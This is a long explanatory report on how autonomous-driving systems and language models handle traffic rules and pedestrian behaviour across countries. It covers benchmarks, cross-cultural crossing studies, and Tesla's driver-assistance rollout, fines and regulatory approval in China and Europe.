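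One of the team's own examples shows how advice can sound local and still be wrong. An ambulance is approaching from behind on a German motorway, and LLaDA's advice is to move right. In Germany, when motorway traffic is at a crawl or a standstill, drivers in the leftmost lane must move left and everyone else must move right, leaving a corridor between them. In such traffic, a driver in the left lane who followed LLaDA's advice would block the ambulance.

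LLaDA was too slow in 2024 to run inside a car's control loop, and inaccurate scene descriptions could mislead it. Language models have since become much better and cheaper, but even a faster model still needs a correct description, because a system that doesn't detect an ambulance won't look up the rule about ambulances.

Engineers can also train a model on traffic rules without giving it the text of a handbook. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes driving models with symbolic traffic rules, written in a formal notation instead of ordinary language. Someone has to translate each country's traffic code into that notation. LLaDA's designers decided against writing the whole code as logical formulas because it has so many rules and exceptions.

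### Larger models and combined rules

*GeoDrive-Bench* covers only small open models because the team wanted models it could retrain. Larger models may know far more about foreign traffic law. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on rules from five countries. These were leading models in 2025, though newer ones have since overtaken them.

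The questions have five levels of difficulty. The first involves a single rule, the next three combine rules about signs, road markings and other road users, and the fifth involves rules that conflict. For example, the duty to make way for an ambulance might conflict with the ban on crossing a solid line. The team turned the rules into scenes in a driving simulator and gave the models four images of each scene. The models' accuracy fell as the rules became more complicated, especially when they conflicted. Human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of the questions correctly.

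Ma and colleagues kept the countries separate, so each conflict is between two rules of the same country. A model can know both rules and still answer wrongly, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models lack local knowledge.

None of these tests involves driving, so a model that picks the right answer may still plan an illegal path. A driving system may also obey a rule that it can't explain. Ma and colleagues did find some connection between answering questions and driving, since training on their questions reduced a planner's path error by 17.3%.

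### Trained in China, tested elsewhere

In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities across borders. Their dataset contains 3,847 hours of driving videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions. They trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 200,000 examples from China and tested it on four other regions. The table compares its scores with those of the same model trained on examples from all regions. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better, even for path error.

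| Ability | Trained on all regions | China to Europe | China to Japan and Korea | China to US | China to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 93.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Judging the level of risk | 78.7 | 75.3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| Identifying and locating road users | 74.5 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Planning a path (average error) | 53.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
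| Choosing a driving action | 29.5 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The team concludes that describing a scene transfers well, while driving decisions depend more on local conventions. But the high description scores are weak evidence of transfer, because the descriptions follow a simple template covering details such as weather, time of day and number of lanes. GPT-4o scored 92.9 on description without any training on the dataset.

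Identifying and locating road users is a better example of a skill that transferred. The model trained in China scored 74 to 76 in every region, while GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two other general models scored only 45 to 47 without training on the dataset. Some of this advantage may come from learning patterns in the software's estimates of distances and angles, since the team used the same software for every country.

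The low scores for driving actions could reflect a failure to transfer, but there is no test of the China-trained model on new scenes from China, where it might have scored just as badly. Two other models that the team trained on all regions scored only about 11, so a model can do badly on this task even without being moved to a new region. The path scores suggest that the model did not fail to transfer, since it did better abroad than the model trained on all regions did on its own test.

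The action scores also have little to do with traffic rules. The software labelled each action from the car's estimated movement. For example, it counted any leftward change of direction of at least 8 degrees as a left turn, legal or not. To score well, a model has to predict what the driver did next, which may depend on where the driver was going.

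## How pedestrians and drivers negotiate crossings in different countries

Crossing on a red light is against the rules in both France and Japan, but pedestrians did it far more often in Strasbourg than in Nagoya. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed three crossing sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, for an hour a day on six days at each. In a sample of 5,445 crossings, people crossed on red 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg and 2.1% of the time in Nagoya. Traffic law therefore won't help a self-driving car predict what a pedestrian in either city is about to do.

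Many of these pedestrians reached the kerb on green and could cross legally. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya crossed before the light changed. These rates are more relevant than those for all pedestrians when a car approaches a crossing where someone is waiting.

Pedestrians influenced one another in both cities. When somebody crossed on red, people in Strasbourg were twice as likely to follow as people in Nagoya. When the light turned green, the first person set off sooner in Strasbourg, but the rest followed faster in Nagoya. The team concluded that people in Japan conform more to those around them but also respect the rules more. It also found that people crossed on red less often than in its earlier study of pedestrians crossing alone, where the rates were 67% in France and 6.9% in Japan. That comparison is shaky, because the new rate for Strasbourg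 is 42% or 76% depending on who is included.

One city can't represent a whole country, and the team called for observations at more sites in both countries. The roads also differed somewhat, since one of the Nagoya crossings had six lanes, and people were less likely to cross wide roads on red. But road width can't explain much of a twentyfold difference.

### How long a gap people need

Where there are no lights, pedestrians have to judge the traffic for themselves. *Gap acceptance* is the decision to cross in the time between one vehicle and the next. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, quote a simple formula for the shortest gap a person will accept:

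critical gap = L / S + F

A pedestrian waits for a gap in traffic of at least L/S + F seconds, where L is the width of the road in metres, S is the person's walking speed in metres per second and F is a safety margin in seconds. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cross a 7-metre road, so with a 1-second margin they will wait for a gap of at least 6 seconds. The margin can depend on the person's age, how hurried they are and perhaps local habit.

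Because people's thresholds differ, a predictor has to work with probabilities. According to Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross*, studies using logistic regression have found that people are more likely to accept longer gaps, and less likely to cross wide roads or step out in front of large vehicles. A model that uses only the length of the gap, g, looks like this:

P(cross | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (g − m)))

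Here m is the gap that half of all pedestrians would accept, and k determines how steeply the probability of acceptance rises around m. Suppose two invented towns both have k = 1.5, but m is 4 seconds in the bold town and 6 seconds in the cautious one.

| Gap | Share who cross in the bold town | Share who cross in the cautious town |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 18% | 1% |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 5% |
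| 5 seconds | 82% | 18% |
| 6 seconds | 95% | 50% |

The same gap in traffic calls for a different prediction in each town, which makes this a rule shift. A predictor fitted in one town will make dangerous or disruptive mistakes in the other.

Suppose a car with a predictor from the cautious town is driving through the bold one at 50 km/h. The road is 7 metres wide, and the car is in the far lane, 4 seconds away from a pedestrian at the kerb. The predictor gives a 5% chance that the person will step out, when the real chance is 50%. A person who steps out will enter the car's lane after 2.5 seconds and still be there when the car arrives. If the car starts braking as soon as the person leaves the kerb, it can stop in time by braking at 1.7 metres per second squared. If it relies on the prediction until the person enters its lane, it has to brake at 4.6 metres per second squared. Martín Serrano,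 Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, classed braking at 1.8 as moderate and at 5 as an emergency.

The opposite mistake can leave a car stuck. Suppose a car with a predictor from the bold town is driving in the cautious one, on a street where cars have priority, and three people are standing at the kerb 3 seconds ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all three will stay put is 97%, but the predictor estimates it at 55%. A car that drives on only when this estimate is at least 90% would therefore stop. More people may reach the kerb while it waits, and on a busy street it might never get through.

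The fix is easy in this example because an engineer only has to change m, and could get the new value from local video. Real pedestrians differ in more ways than that, although the average difference between two countries can be much smaller than two seconds.

### Predictors tested in Germany and Japan

Zhang and colleagues tested how well predictors transfer, using data from a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Participants physically walked across a simulated two-lane street, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between cars. Some trials had a zebra crossing.

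German and Japanese participants crossing alone both accepted a median gap of 6.5 seconds, but the Japanese were more cautious on several measures. Where there was no zebra crossing, they typically waited 12.7 seconds before crossing, compared with 9.5 seconds for the Germans, and on average they accepted slightly larger gaps. The Germans also varied more. When virtual pedestrians crossed in a 4-second gap, the German median fell to 5.5 seconds while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5. Similarly, people in Strasbourg were more willing than people in Nagoya to follow someone taking a risk.

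The table compares predictors trained in the test country with predictors trained in the other country. The last row is for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other rows are for small neural networks.

| Prediction | Germany, trained there | Germany, trained in Japan | Japan, trained there | Japan, trained in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the accepted gap (average error) | 1.08 s | 1.09 s | 1.04 s | 1.05 s |
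| Use of the zebra crossing (accuracy) | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path, predicted before stepping out (average error) | 0.69 m | 0.71 m | 0.67 m | 0.95 m |
| Path, predicted at the moment of stepping out (average error) | 0.41 m | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |

Moving the gap predictor to the other country raised its error by only about a hundredth of a second. This is limited evidence that it works across countries, because its predictions varied much less than people's real choices, and a model that predicts values near the middle will transfer well between two groups with the same median. The test also covered only the gaps that people accepted, so it didn't measure how often the predictor would wrongly predict that a pedestrian would wait, which is the more dangerous mistake for a car.

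Predictions of pedestrians' paths transferred less well, at least from Germany to Japan, where the error rose by about 40%. Most of this increase disappeared when the model was also given the cars' positions at the moment the person stepped out. A car can therefore rely less on national habits if it waits to see what the person does, but as the braking example shows, it doesn't always have time to wait.

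A network trained on data from both Germany and Japan predicted gaps with an average error of 1.064 seconds, and adding the country each person was in as an input raised the error to 1.076 seconds. The country can determine whether a right turn is legal at a red light with no sign, but it added little in this experiment because people from the same country differed so much from one another. The result may not hold on real streets, where a misjudged gap can kill, or for countries that differ more than these two.

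### Pedestrians filmed around the world

Dashcam videos cover far more countries than any experiment. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) contains 36,204 hours of ordinary city driving from YouTube, recorded in 238 countries and territories. It excludes crashes, which people are especially likely to upload. Its training and test splits keep all the footage from one locality together. The team warns against treating its automatically detected labels as verified. *NightSteps* (2026), a smaller dataset, helps fill the gap in night-time footage with scenes from Amsterdam, New York, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Madrid.

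*Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) used an earlier version of CROWD to compare pedestrians in 124 countries and territories. Software counted a crossing when a person moved from one side of the image to the other, and estimated distances from the average height of people in that country. On average, people stood still for 3.2 seconds before crossing and then walked at 1.20 metres per second. Average waits ranged from 1.6 seconds in China to 6.4 seconds in Qatar.

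The national figures for walking speed don't agree well with other measurements. *Pedestrian Planet* gives a crossing speed of 0.88 metres per second for Japan, lower than for Germany (1.10) or France (1.14). In the virtual-reality experiment, the Japanese participants walked slightly faster than the Germans. Pelé and colleagues timed pedestrians on the street and found no significant difference between their sites, with averages of 0.98 to 1.15 in Nagoya and 0.96 to 1.11 in Strasbourg. The footage behind the national figures also ranges from 708 hours for the United States to 39 minutes for Niger.

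Pedestrians waited an average of 3.4 seconds to cross in both Bangladesh and the Netherlands. The researchers suggest that Dutch pedestrians can rely on clear priority at crossings, while people in Bangladesh often have to look for a gap in the traffic and may stop halfway to let vehicles pass. A predictor that had learned only the average wait would not distinguish between these behaviours.

### Eye contact, headlights and horns

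Pedestrians also look for signs of what a driver intends to do. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) describes how people at crossings without signals often make eye contact with the driver to check that the car will stop. When a car has no driver to make eye contact with, people have to judge what it will do from how it moves.

Martín Serrano and colleagues compared how 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney, Australia, crossed in front of a driverless car in virtual reality. The car braked gently, braked hard or failed to stop in time, while virtual pedestrians behaved cautiously or boldly. In six of the nine combinations, the Spanish participants stepped out while the car was clearly further away. The team read this as more daring, because the participants committed themselves before they could be sure that the car would yield. In the German–Japanese experiment, by contrast, taking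 a larger gap was a sign of caution, because the cars stopped for people only at the zebra crossing. A system that predicts crossings only from the distance to the car could easily confuse daring with caution.

The Australian results are hard to attribute to a national culture. The groups were small, they used different headsets, and 60% of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin.

Drivers have a larger vocabulary of signals. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, collected examples from research, blogs and experts in different countries:

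| Signal | Meaning in one place | Meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Two quick flashes of the lights | Thanks or giving way (Hungary) | A warning (Italy), or an intention to overtake or merge (Germany) |
| Hazard lights | Thanks, or an invitation to pass (Arab countries) | Parking or an emergency (parts of Canada) |
| Raised hand or palm | Thanks (France) | Yielding or stopping (Canada) |
| Horn | A warning only, by law (Germany, Sweden) | Also a greeting or a sign of frustration (India, Vietnam) |

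A self-driving car that mistook an Italian driver's warning flash for the Hungarian signal to go ahead could pull out in front of someone who had no intention of slowing down. Misreading a horn is usually less dangerous, but a car that braked whenever it heard one would make little progress in Hanoi, where drivers honk often.

The table is more useful as a list of signals to check than as a reference for what they mean. Dong and colleagues note that very few scientific studies compare lights and gestures. The table lists the same Hawaiian hand sign twice under different names, once as a sign of relaxation in the United States and once as a sign of thanks in Japan. It also lists two flashes as a warning in Britain. The British Highway Code tells drivers never to assume that flashing headlights are an invitation to proceed, presumably because many drivers use them that way.

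The evidence is somewhat better for signals that drivers give through their speed. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which people in Britain expected a car joining a motorway to speed up, while people in Germany clearly preferred it to slow down. At crossings, pedestrians often take a slow approach as a sign that a car will yield, so they may think a car that creeps forward to claim its turn is giving way. It is still unclear how much this interpretation varies between countries.

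### Should a car copy local habits?

A car can predict a habit without copying it. In Strasbourg it should expect pedestrians to cross on red, but it doesn't have to run red lights itself. Some local habits are also lawful and cost little to copy. According to Dong and colleagues, drivers on main roads in China commonly slow down to let others merge even when they have the right of way. The dispute is about habits that break the law or raise the risk, such as driving on when a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing. (A product setting that permits speeding comes up in the section on Tesla's driver assistance.)

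Supporters of copying local drivers can argue that even a legal manoeuvre may be dangerous if others don't expect it. *GeoDrive-Bench* describes pedestrians in India as having priority at crossings without lights, but notes that compliance is weak. Suppose a self-driving car stops for someone at such a crossing on a road with two lanes in each direction. The person steps out, and a driver in the next lane, who didn't expect anyone to stop, hits them. A car that keeps to its own standards can also block a junction and lead the drivers behind it to overtake dangerously.

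Opponents can reply that a common habit may still be dangerous. Pelé and colleagues cite an Australian study in which crossing on red carried eight times the collision risk of crossing on green. That figure concerns pedestrians, so it doesn't measure the effect of a car that copies local drivers, but it does show why popularity is a poor test of safety. A company that programmed its cars to copy illegal habits would also be deliberately breaking the law in every car that ran its software. And people may not want cars to drive as they do. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents preferred an automated car to drive more conservatively than they did.

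The case against copying a local habit seems stronger when the habit endangers people outside the car, because they haven't agreed to the risk. Stopping can be dangerous, as in the zebra crossing example, but driving on isn't the only alternative. The car could, for instance, slow down early to give the drivers around it time to notice.

Local habits may also change in response to self-driving cars. Ye and colleagues note that some people expect automated vehicles always to yield and may step out more aggressively as a result. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of adaptation in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. Their simulated pedestrian learned by trial and error, with rewards for crossing and penalties for delay, near misses and collisions. After further training among slower cars that yielded more often, it hesitated less and ran or stepped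 back less often. The simulations didn't use data from any real country, and cars hit the pedestrian in 7.5% of the original ones, far more often than in real life. But if real people adapt in a similar way, a car that always yields could lead more pedestrians to step out in front of it and block its way.

In the Moral Machine, an online survey, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it was about to kill someone. The survey collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

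The main objection is that choices in such rare dilemmas reveal little about ordinary yielding. In the survey, someone is certain to die and participants choose whom the car kills. At a real kerb, the car usually has time to slow down, and the difficulty is predicting whether the person will step out. A preference for sparing lawful pedestrians doesn't determine how early to brake or how long to wait. The participants were also volunteers who had found the website, so they didn't represent their countries' populations.

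## Tesla's driver assistance in China and Europe

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes on city streets and motorways while a person watches the road. Tesla developed it mainly on American roads and sells it in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Drivers in China began to report traffic fines soon after Tesla released a version there in February 2025. The Netherlands approved a version in April 2026, but European regulators disagree about whether one country's tests are good enough for the others.

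The driver remains responsible for what the car does. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. If a driver keeps looking away, the system gives warnings and eventually becomes unavailable for a while.

The driver's role makes it hard to tell how well the software copes with a new country, because most of its errors never become incidents:

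incidents per km = software errors per km × share of errors that the driver fails to correct

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km at home, and drivers miss one in 1,000 of these errors. That gives one incident per million kilometres. Now suppose errors are ten times as common abroad, but their frequency keeps drivers so alert that they miss only one in 10,000. The incident rate is the same, even though the software makes ten times as many errors. Counting how often drivers take over would show the difference.

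Tesla has changed the system's name several times. In China, it replaced "FSD" with "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in March 2025. In Europe, it renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in autumn 2026. The RDW said Tesla made the European change on its own initiative, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). But Nordic officials had already asked in May whether the old name misled buyers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*.

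### Fines on Chinese roads

Chinese owners reported that their cars drove in bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines, went straight on from turn-only lanes and used bus lanes at hours when cars are banned. Cameras enforce many of these rules, so an error that harms nobody can still lead to a fine and lost licence points. One blogger collected seven fines in a single drive. In a Chinese press test, testers counted 34 violations and had to intervene 24 times.

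None of this gives an error rate. People are more likely to post a drive with seven fines than a drive with none. A hundred clips of bus-lane errors could mean one error per thousand trips or one per hundred thousand, depending on how many trips people made. The press test is better in this respect because the testers also counted the uneventful stretches, but it was only one test. Its 34 violations would be more informative if compared with the number an ordinary driver commits on the same streets.

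The reports do agree about the type of error. The typical complaint is that the car used a part of the road that the law reserves for other traffic or another time of day, not that it failed to detect a vehicle.

In July 2025, the car website Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV tested 36 models in staged hazards, such as an accident scene on a motorway at night. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenarios. BYD's Denza Z9GT and the Huawei-backed Aito M9 passed three, and Xiaomi's SU7 passed one. Each car had few attempts, so luck may have affected the exact ranking. Still, Tesla did well at avoiding collisions, a task that is much the same in every country, while its customers were getting fines for breaking local rules.

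The reported errors involve different kinds of shift:

| Reported error | Likely kind of shift | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a solid white line | Rule shift | In much of the United States, a single solid white line only discourages lane changes. In China, it forbids them. |
| Driving in a bicycle lane | Rule shift and input shift | California tells drivers to move into the bicycle lane before turning right. Many Chinese bicycle lanes are also wide enough to look like car lanes. |
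| Going straight on from a turn-only lane | Input shift | Both countries forbid it, but the signs and junctions look different. |
| Using a bus lane at the wrong time | Input shift and missing information | The answer depends on a sign in Chinese and on the time of day. |

These are inferences from the traffic rules, since Tesla hasn't published an analysis of the errors. The bus lane resembles the red-light example from the first section, except that the rule varies by time of day instead of by country. Suppose a lane is closed to cars during rush hour, for a total of four hours a day. A model that sees the lane but ignores the sign and the clock can only learn that driving there is legal with a probability of 20/24, or 0.83. It will tend to use the lane even at rush hour, when driving there is illegal and most people are on the road.

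Some of the errors may be unrelated to the move between countries. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether FSD correctly detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites allegations that cars using the system made manoeuvres that may have broken traffic law. A car that sometimes misreads a turn-only lane in the United States will also do so in Shanghai. Measuring the effect of the move would require comparing the same software's violations per kilometre in both countries.

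### Training without local recordings

The obvious remedy is further training on local recordings, which cut a prediction model's error by about three-quarters in the South Korean study described earlier. Tesla's large fleet in China could supply such recordings, but the company couldn't use them in the normal way because of Chinese rules in force since October 2021. These require companies to keep important vehicle data in the country unless they pass a security assessment. Important data includes video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or licence plates.

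In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China wouldn't let Tesla send its training video abroad and that the US government wouldn't let it train its driver assistance system in China. He said Tesla was therefore using publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets, together with simulation. He also said bus lanes were one of the biggest difficulties, because drivers automatically get a ticket if they enter one at the wrong time.

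Public videos can show a model what Chinese signs, scooters and road markings look like, so they should help with input shift. They are less suitable for teaching traffic rules. A typical dashcam video shows only the view ahead, while a Tesla has cameras on all sides, and the video doesn't record whether the driver was later fined. If a model imitates a driver who cuts through a bicycle lane, it learns an offence as correct driving.

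A detailed map would supply the rules more directly, because it can list the opening hours of every bus lane. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Baidu, whose maps Tesla uses in China, had sent engineers to help Tesla use map data on lane markings and traffic signals better. But the map has to be up to date, and the car still has to work out which lane it is in.

Musk pointed out that Tesla had come top in the Dongchedi test without any local training data. That is good evidence that collision avoidance transfers well. But the test didn't measure whether the cars kept out of bus lanes, so it doesn't prove that local data are unnecessary, although it is sometimes taken that way.

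### What Tesla suspended in China

In March 2025, Tesla offered Chinese owners a month's free trial of the system but suspended the offer after about a week. It said the trial would resume once the approval process was complete. The suspension did not apply to software that customers had already bought, although some headlines suggested that Tesla had withdrawn the whole system.

An announcement in May 2026 caused similar confusion. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that only the name Tesla Assisted Driving appeared on the company's Chinese website, with a note about functions to come later. Tesla did not yet release the fuller version that owners were waiting for. In November 2025, Musk had hoped for approval by February or March 2026. In early December 2026, approval still had no fixed date, though Musk hoped for it that month.

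### How one country's approval can spread

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle or system in advance. There is an international rule for driver assistance, UN Regulation 171, but Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, explains that Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with it. The Netherlands therefore used an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which requires an equivalent level of safety. According to the RDW, Ford had already used the same article for a hands-free system on motorways. The procedure works as follows:

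1. A national authority tests the system and grants a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. The RDW did this on 10 April 2026.
2. Other member states can recognise the approval on their own roads. As Electrek (2026) noted, this isn't automatic.
3. The authority applies to the European Commission for approval throughout the EU, and a committee of member states votes. According to Claims Journal (2026), a majority requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
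4. If the vote succeeds, the approval applies in all 27 states. If it fails, the provisional approvals lapse after six months.

By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had recognised the Dutch approval. By December, before the committee had voted, national decisions had made the system available in twelve of the 27 EU countries, including the Netherlands and Italy.

The population requirement gives large countries a lot of influence. Sweden and Finland have both raised concerns, but together they have less than 4% of the EU's population. Norway is also sceptical but can't vote because it isn't a member. Germany has almost a fifth of the population. It hasn't recognised the Dutch approval, but its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, supports a prompt decision in favour of the system across Europe, according to *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, a statement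 from his ministry (BMV).

### What the RDW tested

The Dutch authority, RDW, spent about 18 months assessing Tesla's FSD Supervised. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. The tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

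The RDW can't have driven most of that distance in its own tests, since 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours would mean an average speed of 600 km/h, so most of it must have come from Tesla's vehicles. The RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. This is better than accepting the company's figures without checking them, but Tesla is still the main source of evidence on long-term driving.

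The assessment compared recent Teslas that had the system, driven as test vehicles, with recent Teslas that didn't. This avoids an unfair comparison with older cars, but the drivers may have differed. Test drivers probably watch the road more closely than a commuter who has used the system every day for six months.

A distance of 1.8 million kilometres is also too short to compare rates of fatal crashes. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to about 0.01 deaths on average. The comparison must have relied on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, hard braking or takeovers, but the RDW doesn't specify which ones or give the results in its explanation.

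The RDW also became more cautious in describing the system's safety. When it announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote that the system was "at least as safe as" the others. Both times it gave strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, not the software's ability to handle European roads.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

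In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given its own published safety statistics to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden. According to Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026), ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reports that they considered the statistics misleading marketing.

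An invented example shows how such statistics can mislead even if every number in them is correct. Suppose human drivers and an assistance system are equally safe, with 0.1 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and 0.5 in cities. People do half of their ordinary driving on motorways, but they use the system there 90% of the time:

ordinary driving: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 crashes per million km

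with the system: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 crashes per million km

The system appears more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either type of road. Newer cars, more careful owners and different definitions of a crash can distort the comparison in the same way.

The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. He accepted that people could doubt Tesla's claims but said the claims had played no part in the RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). The RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

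The minister and the researchers could both be right, because Tesla's published statistics may be misleading and the RDW may have based its decision on other data. Outsiders can't check this, because the RDW treats much of the evidence as commercially sensitive. Tesla has also pressed for secrecy, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026). Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that the system was seven times safer than a human driver but, according to Matta, offered no evidence.

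### A setting that allowed speeding

The European version of Tesla's driver assistance originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. According to Claims Journal, "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, while "Speed Offset" allows speeds above the legal limit. Tesla had in effect built an unwritten norm, that people often drive a little over the limit, into a product for countries with different limits and attitudes to speeding.

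Sweden indicated it might oppose the system because of this. An Estonian transport official shared the concern but explained that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also said drivers are responsible for obeying speed limits.

That argument settles who pays the fine, but it doesn't make speeding any safer. A car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed v, where a is its deceleration:

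braking distance = v² / (2a)

With a 50% margin, a car can drive at 75 km/h where the limit is 50. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop, compared with 14 metres at the legal speed. With a 10% margin, it can drive at 55 km/h and needs 17 metres. These figures exclude the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

Afonso (2026) reported on 3 November that the RDW had approved Tesla's request to cut FSD's speed margin from 50% to 10%. According to Jakobi, the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, so the driver has to choose to speed on every trip. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and they get earlier warnings when they stop paying attention.

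The speeding was the easiest of the system's problems in China and Europe to fix, because it came from a setting and nobody had to collect data or retrain a model. The car can still exceed the speed limit by a smaller amount, although a margin of zero would have been just as easy to program.

### Objections from the European Transport Safety Council

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, has been the most persistent critic of the approval. In June 2026, it wrote to the transport ministers of the countries that hadn't yet recognised the approval, asking them to wait for published evidence from real roads and public answers to four questions (ETSC, 2026).

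The first was whether anyone had independently shown that the system improves safety and adds no new risks. ETSC argued that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires, such as automatic emergency braking, which a Tesla has even without FSD. The RDW replies that it tested the system at length and found it at least as safe as other assistance systems. That doesn't fully answer the question, since those systems may not improve safety.

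The council also asked why Europe should adopt a system that American authorities were investigating for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras had poor visibility. The RDW had already said that the American and European versions use different software and are "NOT comparable". This is a reasonable answer if the European version lacks these faults, but it also means that billions of kilometres of American driving can't count as evidence that the European version is safe. The two versions may still make some similar errors, since ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) cites footage from the Netherlands in which a car crosses a solid line.

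Another concern was that drivers would come to trust the system too much after months of ordinary use. To address this, the RDW relies on sensors that monitor the driver. These can detect whether someone is looking at the road, but not easily whether they are thinking about it. Track tests don't help much either, because drivers who know an examiner is watching will pay attention.

Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate serious crashes. In June, the board began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house and killed a woman. When a Swiss representative asked who would monitor the system in countries that recognised the approval, the RDW said that it would contact a country's authorities to discuss any situation that arose there. That leaves open who would examine the car and publish the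 findings after a serious crash.

The council has also criticised the procedure. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) urged the Commission to take the decision openly, because the committee of member states meets in private. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) described emails in which several regulators expressed scepticism about the technology and its claimed benefits. Denmark recognised the approval in June even though the Danish motoring association FDM said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

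### Incidents since the approval

In June 2026, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define a relevant incident, and it is unclear whether the system was on for the whole distance. The cars averaged about 600 kilometres each in about ten weeks, while an average Dutch car would cover more than 2,000 in that time. This suggests either that the RDW counted only driving with the system on, or that many of the cars received the software late.

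If the RDW counted only serious crashes as relevant, 24 million kilometres is too short a distance to show much. Ordinary Dutch driving would cause about 0.12 deaths over that distance on average. A system five times as dangerous would cause 0.6 on average, and would still have a 55% chance of causing none. The RDW's figure is more reassuring if it also counted minor crashes and dangerous near misses.

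On 1 December, NodoZone reported that, according to the RDW, no relevant incidents had required the authority to intervene since April. NodoZone points out that the system may still have made errors and drivers may still have had to take over. The RDW gave no new figures for the distance driven with the system on or for how often drivers took control. Tesla must report to the RDW every month instead of every year, so the RDW probably has much more information than it has published.

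### The vote expected on 15 December

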